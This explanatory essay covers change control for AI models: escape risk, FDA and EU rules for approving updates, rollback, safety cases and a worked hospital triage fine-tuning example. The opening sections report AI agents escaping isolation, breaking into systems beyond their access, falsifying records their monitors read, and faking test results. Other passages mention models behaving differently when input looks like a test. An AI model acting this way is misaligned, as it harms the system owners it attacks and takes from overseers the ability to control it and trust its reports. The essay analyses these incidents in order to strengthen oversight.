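An engineer can calculate the force of the liquid behind a closed valve, and if the valve holds, the liquid stays there. An AI agent that can't get through one barrier tries another. Suppose each escape attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. One agent that makes 100 attempts escapes about 1% of the time. If 1,200 agents each make 100 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and it can then tell the others how. This example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why a barrier that is good enough for a passive hazard may be useless against one that acts. Several barriers in a row also help less than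 usual, because an agent that has passed the first can stay and work on the second.

Agents may also interfere with the instruments used to monitor them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the ag’s records it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs its monitors used. Even if OpenAI is right, people who monitor agents have to consider whether the agents are trying to change the readings, which isn't a concern for an engineer reading a pump's pressure gauge.

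Checking a capable agent's isolation once, at the start of a job, is therefore not enough. Someone also has to watch the agent while it works and be able to stop it quickly.

### Ordinary errors or a new hazard?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. The harness is the software around the model. This view has considerable merit, since the connection was open by mistake and Claude got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view of OpenAI's case, in which staff had several chances to stop the agents.

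OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and fears it may be the last. Each company's interpretation also serves its own interests, since a configuration error reflects less badly on Anthropic's models and an unprecedented event makes OpenAI's missed alarms easier to forgive.

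The mistakes were ordinary, but they did this much damage only because of what the models could do. An ordinary program on a machine with an open connection would not have searched 9,000 addresses for something to attack. AISI's case is the hardest to explain as a configuration error. Faulty instructions made some of its tasks look impossible, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. It is unclear how far the agents believed the people they were deceiving were real.

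METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This total doesn't measure how often such incidents occur. METR wants outside experts to investigate the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. Investigators can use network logs to trace how an agent escaped, but they need access to the model to find out why it kept trying.

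## Which change-control rules can be applied to AI

Since 1992, American chemical plants have had to practise management of change, which means reviewing a change before making it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union now ask the makers of some AI products to do something similar, mostly for products that can injure people or affect their rights.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

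The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that reads scans or sorts patients. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety normally needs a new application, which is slow for an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has provided for a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits along with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), defines the plan's three parts:

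1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* adds that it should give the expected frequency of updates and set limits on automatic ones.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with the pass marks fixed beforehand. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
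3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change. The FDA also wants an assessment of all the changes together.

A plan may not change what the device is for. Under the agency's 2023 draft, as summarised by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, a plan could include retraining on more data, accepting images from a new model of scanner, or improving results for a particular group of patients. A new intended use needed a new application, as did a change to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients on the label. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the types of change that qualify differ little between the draft and the final text, though McCarty (2024) reports in *FDA's AI PCCP final guidance relaxes indication for use restrictions* that the agency loosened the limit on indications. A maker who departs from the plan's methods also has to apply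 again.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides nurses and other staff through an ultrasound scan of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 together with a plan for later changes, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has since changed under a change-control plan, the maker of the new device has to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, a series of small approved changes could become the starting point for a device quite unlike any the agency had reviewed.

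It is hard to judge how well the plans work in practice. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites audits that found manufacturers' submissions did not include enough technical detail to evaluate a model's reliability.

### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of product. It classes systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets requirements including those on accuracy, data and human oversight. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment. A change counts as one if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not foresee it in the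 first assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements.

For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned, documented and had assessed at the start. This is close to the FDA's plan, which also requires the maker to say what it will change before it knows how the change will turn out.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

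The EU AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original.

Very little fine-tuning comes near that threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and fine-tuning takes about as much computing power per token, a company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become its provider. Yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. At 500 tokens each, that many examples would come to 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold. Afdideh and colleagues cite a similar objection by Hacker and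 Holweg, that some techniques substantially alter a model's behaviour with negligible computing power. The threshold does not indicate how dangerous a change is, but it is defensible as a way to decide who has to document a whole general-purpose model, since a much lower one would put that duty on many small firms.

### Which changes can be undone

A reviewer needs to know what somebody did to the model, and the vocabulary is loose. "Fine-tuning" can mean adjusting every weight, adjusting a few layers or training a small add-on. Afdideh and colleagues sort 48 methods by six properties: what changes, why, what data the method needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects, and which types of model it suits. For change control, the duration is especially useful because it largely determines how to undo the change:

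| Method | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or document added to one request | That request | Leave it out next time |
| Instructions or documents that a company maintains for all requests | Until somebody edits them | Restore the previous text |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights | Permanent, but in a separate part | Remove the adapter |
| Retraining | Permanent | Reload the old weights |
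| Continual learning, in which the model keeps adjusting to new data | Accumulates | Reload a saved copy and lose what the model has learnt since |

A company that overwrites a model's old weights may be unable to undo a bad change, because further training can hide an unwanted behavior without removing it. Undoing changes is hardest with continual learning, because there may be no obvious last good version to restore. The company therefore has to save copies on a schedule and test each one.

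### Telling users about an update

Doctors who work with a system for months learn when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity, meaning that expert users can't tell why the current version answers the same input differently from the previous one.

Their example is an imagined system that recommends whether to treat stroke patients on the spot, transfer them to a specialist centre or monitor them. After the hospitals upgrade their scanners, the maker retrains the model on newer cases. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. The update stays within the approved limits, so nobody has to assess the system again. Four days later, a doctor who has not heard about the change monitors a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre.

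Announcing every update would bury the few that matter. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose a threshold. The maker measures a fixed set of properties when the system goes into use and again after each update. In the simplest version, it adds up the differences:

distance = |change in first measure| + |change in second measure| + …

If the distance exceeds a preset limit, users get a short notice on the screen where they work, with a list of the patients affected. A change that takes the system outside its approved range leads to a new assessment or a rollback instead.

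Whether the rule works depends on which measures the maker chooses. Suppose accuracy rises from 92% to 93%, transfers of patients over 75 rise from 30% to 38%, and the limit is 5 points. If the maker measures only accuracy, the distance is 1 and the doctors get no notice. If it also measures those transfers, the distance is 9 and they get one. Comparing each update with the original version catches slow changes that add up. But once the system has moved past the limit, every later update triggers another notice until somebody resets the starting point, and busy staff may stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the idea on users.

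### Updates with a mathematical guarantee

A test measures only one new version of a model. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove in advance that no permitted update can damage an old ability too much. The method calculates a lower and an upper limit for each weight. While every weight stays between its limits, the model's accuracy on the original task can't fall below a set minimum, whatever data the update uses. If training pushes a weight from 2.0 to 2.6 and its upper limit is 2.3, the program sets it to 2.3.

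To find the limits, the program works out the lowest and highest values each step of the calculation could produce with the weights anywhere in their ranges. From these it derives the worst possible accuracy on a set of test cases. It then widens the ranges while keeping that worst case acceptable, because with narrow ranges the model could hardly learn anything new.

The test cases are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a margin. For N cases and a chance β of being wrong, it is

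margin = √(ln(1/β) ÷ (2N))

With 1,000 cases and a 5% chance of being wrong, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the worst case on the sample has to be about 94% to guarantee 90% accuracy.

So far the method works only on small models or small parts of large ones, and it is far from being able to certify an update to a chatbot. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied it to a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, and to the last layer of ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights. They also trained a single layer on top of fixed language models from OpenAI and others to sort texts into categories such as hate speech. In deeper networks the calculated worst case becomes far too pessimistic, and the early layers can end up almost frozen. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on cases like the old ones, so a certified update could still make the model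 worse for a small group of patients.

### Safety cases for a changed model

When nobody can prove that an update is safe, a developer can still use several kinds of evidence to argue that it is, as OpenAI has proposed for training. Feakins and colleagues object that most published safety cases for frontier AI start too late. The developer builds a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. Aircraft makers also run tests, but they rely just as much on the engineering decisions they made throughout development to reduce danger. In industries like theirs, a safety case begins with the first design and continues until the system is retired.

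An update can invalidate part of the argument. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, likewise warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration still holds after a material change. Developers can address this by recording which changes would undermine each claim. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with poisons, the evidence is a set of refusal tests that someone has to repeat after any change to the weights. If the developer claims that only hospital staff can reach the model, the evidence is a check of the login system, which retraining does not affect.

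Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and that building a case for safety harms their judgement. In answer to Greenblatt and other critics, Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can become a rubber stamp, but reply that a good one gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Their example, which covers deception and help with weapons of mass destruction, is an outline assembled from published research, and it does not show that a fuller safety case would have stopped a bad update.

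### A hospital fine-tunes a triage model

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a language model that reads the nurse's notes and marks each patient as urgent or able to wait. A nurse makes the final decision. The model often misreads abbreviations that local nurses use, so the hospital wants to fine-tune it on 20,000 past cases. The numbers in this example are invented.

The hospital first classifies the change. New weights are not a replacement in kind, but the purpose and the patients stay the same. The work can therefore go ahead under an advance plan if the model's maker has one that lists retraining on local notes. The plan belongs to the maker, so the hospital should not do the work alone. Using the model for children when the maker has authorisation only for adults would be a separate change and would probably need a new application.

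Next, nurses, doctors and engineers review the hazards, much as in a HAZOP. The most dangerous deviation is "less urgent than it should be". An easily overlooked cause is staff mistakes in the past cases. If staff tended to underrate confused elderly patients, the model will learn to do the same. "More urgent" is also harmful, because a long urgent queue delays the people who belong in it. The reviewers check connected software as well. If an alarm on the doctors' screen is triggered by the word "urgent", it will not go off when the new version writes "immediate".

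Before anyone trains the model, the team writes down the limits it must meet. The new version may not miss more urgent cases in total than the old one did, or more than 10% of them in any age group. It may mark at most 30% of non-urgent patients as urgent. People who have spent weeks on a model will be tempted to decide that 12% is close enough, but that is harder to do if they have already agreed on 10%.

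The team then runs regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. It gives both versions 1,000 urgent cases from the maker's original tests and 1,000 from the hospital, all of them kept out of the training data:

| Urgent cases | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, under 75 (800) | 60 | 41 |
| Original tests, 75 and over (200) | 20 | 34 |
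| Local notes, under 75 (800) | 96 | 28 |
| Local notes, 75 and over (200) | 24 | 32 |

The new version fails because it misses 17% of the older patients on the original tests and 16% on the local notes, even though total misses fall from 80 to 75 and from 120 to 60, respectively. The case-by-case comparison is also a warning, because on the original tests the new version corrects 35 of the old version's misses but adds 30 of its own.

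The team adds more older patients to the training data and tries again. It needs more test cases than before, and they must be new, because a model adjusted until it passes one test may do poorly on others. The second attempt misses 56 of 800 older patients, or 7%. Chance could shift this rate by about two percentage points either way, which would still leave it under the limit. The second attempt also meets the other limits.

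For the first two weeks of the release, the new version runs in the background while nurses see only the old version's answers. It then goes to one desk, which handles a quarter of the patients. If the department gets 20 urgent patients a day, the desk sees about 70 in two weeks. A version that misses 5% of them would miss three or four, and one that misses 8% would miss five or six, a difference too small to notice. The trial can catch a version that crashes or marks almost nobody as urgent, but finding a subtler fault takes months of monitoring.

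To check the model, the hospital follows up patients whom the model marked as able to wait but who needed intensive care within a day. Counting how often nurses agree with the model is not enough, because they may have got used to following it. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two ways a model's surroundings can change. The inputs can change, for example when the hospital introduces a new admission form, and software can often detect this without data on patient outcomes. Which symptoms are dangerous can also change, for example when a new disease appears, and the hospital will usually discover this only from the outcomes. The supplier may also update the model whenever it chooses, so the contract should require advance notice, as Bradley recommends in *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*.

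Finally, the hospital prepares a rollback. It saves the old weights with their instructions, settings and software, and practises restoring the whole set. If the share of patients marked as urgent drops by a third in a day, the system switches back automatically. Switching back doesn't help patients whom a faulty version has already sent to the waiting room, so the hospital also needs a list of them and someone to reassess them at once.

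### Which engineering safeguards carry over

Versioning, limits set in advance and rollback suit AI well. A developer can restore a model's old weights exactly, whereas nobody can return a refinery to an exact earlier state. The version record has to include the instructions, tools and serving software, because faults outside the weights caused the complaints about Claude. Limits are easy to enforce because a program can run thousands of tests overnight, but they cover only what somebody thought to measure. OpenAI did not measure flattery when it updated GPT-4o. Rollback works only on copies that the developer controls, so a company cannot recall weights it has published for anyone to download.

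OSHA's exemption for replacements in kind is hard to apply to AI. It depends on a design specification, and nobody can write one that covers everything people might ask a language model. Even retraining on the same data from a different random starting point produces different weights, and the new model may answer some questions differently. Only an exact copy of the weights file is a replacement in kind, and it can still give worse answers on a server with faulty software. A developer should therefore treat every new set of weights as a change and decide only how much testing it needs.

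Isolating components is harder still. An adapter is a separate file, but while attached it can affect every answer the model gives. Testing each part separately is also not enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that parts of a robot that work individually can fail together if they rest on incompatible assumptions. The limits on weights in *Provably Safe Model Updates* are the closest equivalent to isolating equipment by closing a valve, but so far they work only at a small scale.

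Failure probabilities are the other weak point. Nuclear analysts can rely on the service records of similar pumps, but a new version of a model has no record, and its failures depend on what people ask it. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI because the uncertainty is so great. Tests can still limit how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If N independent tests produce no failure, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A thousand clean tests therefore support a rate below about 1 in 330, while a rate below one in a million would take 3 million clean tests, all resembling real use. The triage team can use this method because it is measuring misses of several per cent. It isn't adequate for a developer worried about a rare catastrophe, especially if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

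### The cost of delay

In the triage example, the first new version was better than the old one for most patients, but the hospital's own limit kept it out of use. Strict change control delays fixes and leaves old faults in place, which is a serious objection to it. Suppose the second attempt took 30 days, during which 600 urgent patients arrived, 120 of them aged 75 or over. Based on the tests on local notes, the old version would miss 72 and the rejected version 36. A nurse would catch some of the 36 extra misses before they caused harm, but probably not all.

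The hospital could have reduced that harm by using the new version for younger patients and the old one for everyone else, which together would miss about 31. Running two versions is itself a change, and the hospital would have to decide what to do when a patient's age is missing. Still, restricting an update to the people it helps is often better than accepting or rejecting it for everyone.

A further application to a regulator would make the delay much longer. If it took another 90 days, the old version would miss about 108 more cases than the rejected one. Regulators can avoid this delay by approving classes of change in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if an authorised plan covers retraining on more older patients, the maker needs no new marketing application each time it retrains in this way.

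Approving a class of changes in advance should remove only the need to apply for approval each time. CrowdStrike in effect gave its detection rules advance approval and also skipped the trial. Each change in an approved class still needs tests in proportion to its possible effects. Bradley suggests three levels: a written record for minor changes, a performance check for moderate ones, and full or partial revalidation for major ones. The level should depend on how much the model's behaviour changes, which the team may not know until it has run at least a short regression test.

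A plan can't list an emergency that nobody foresaw, such as a newly discovered way to make a model give dangerous advice. For such emergencies, a developer needs a faster procedure that allows only the narrowest change that will work, preferably switching off a feature, and requires a full review within days. Advance approval suits a triage model better than a general chatbot because a triage model has one purpose, so its maker can predict most of the changes it will need and most of the ways those changes could hurt patients. A chatbot's maker can list the changes it intends, but not everything that people will use the chatbot for.
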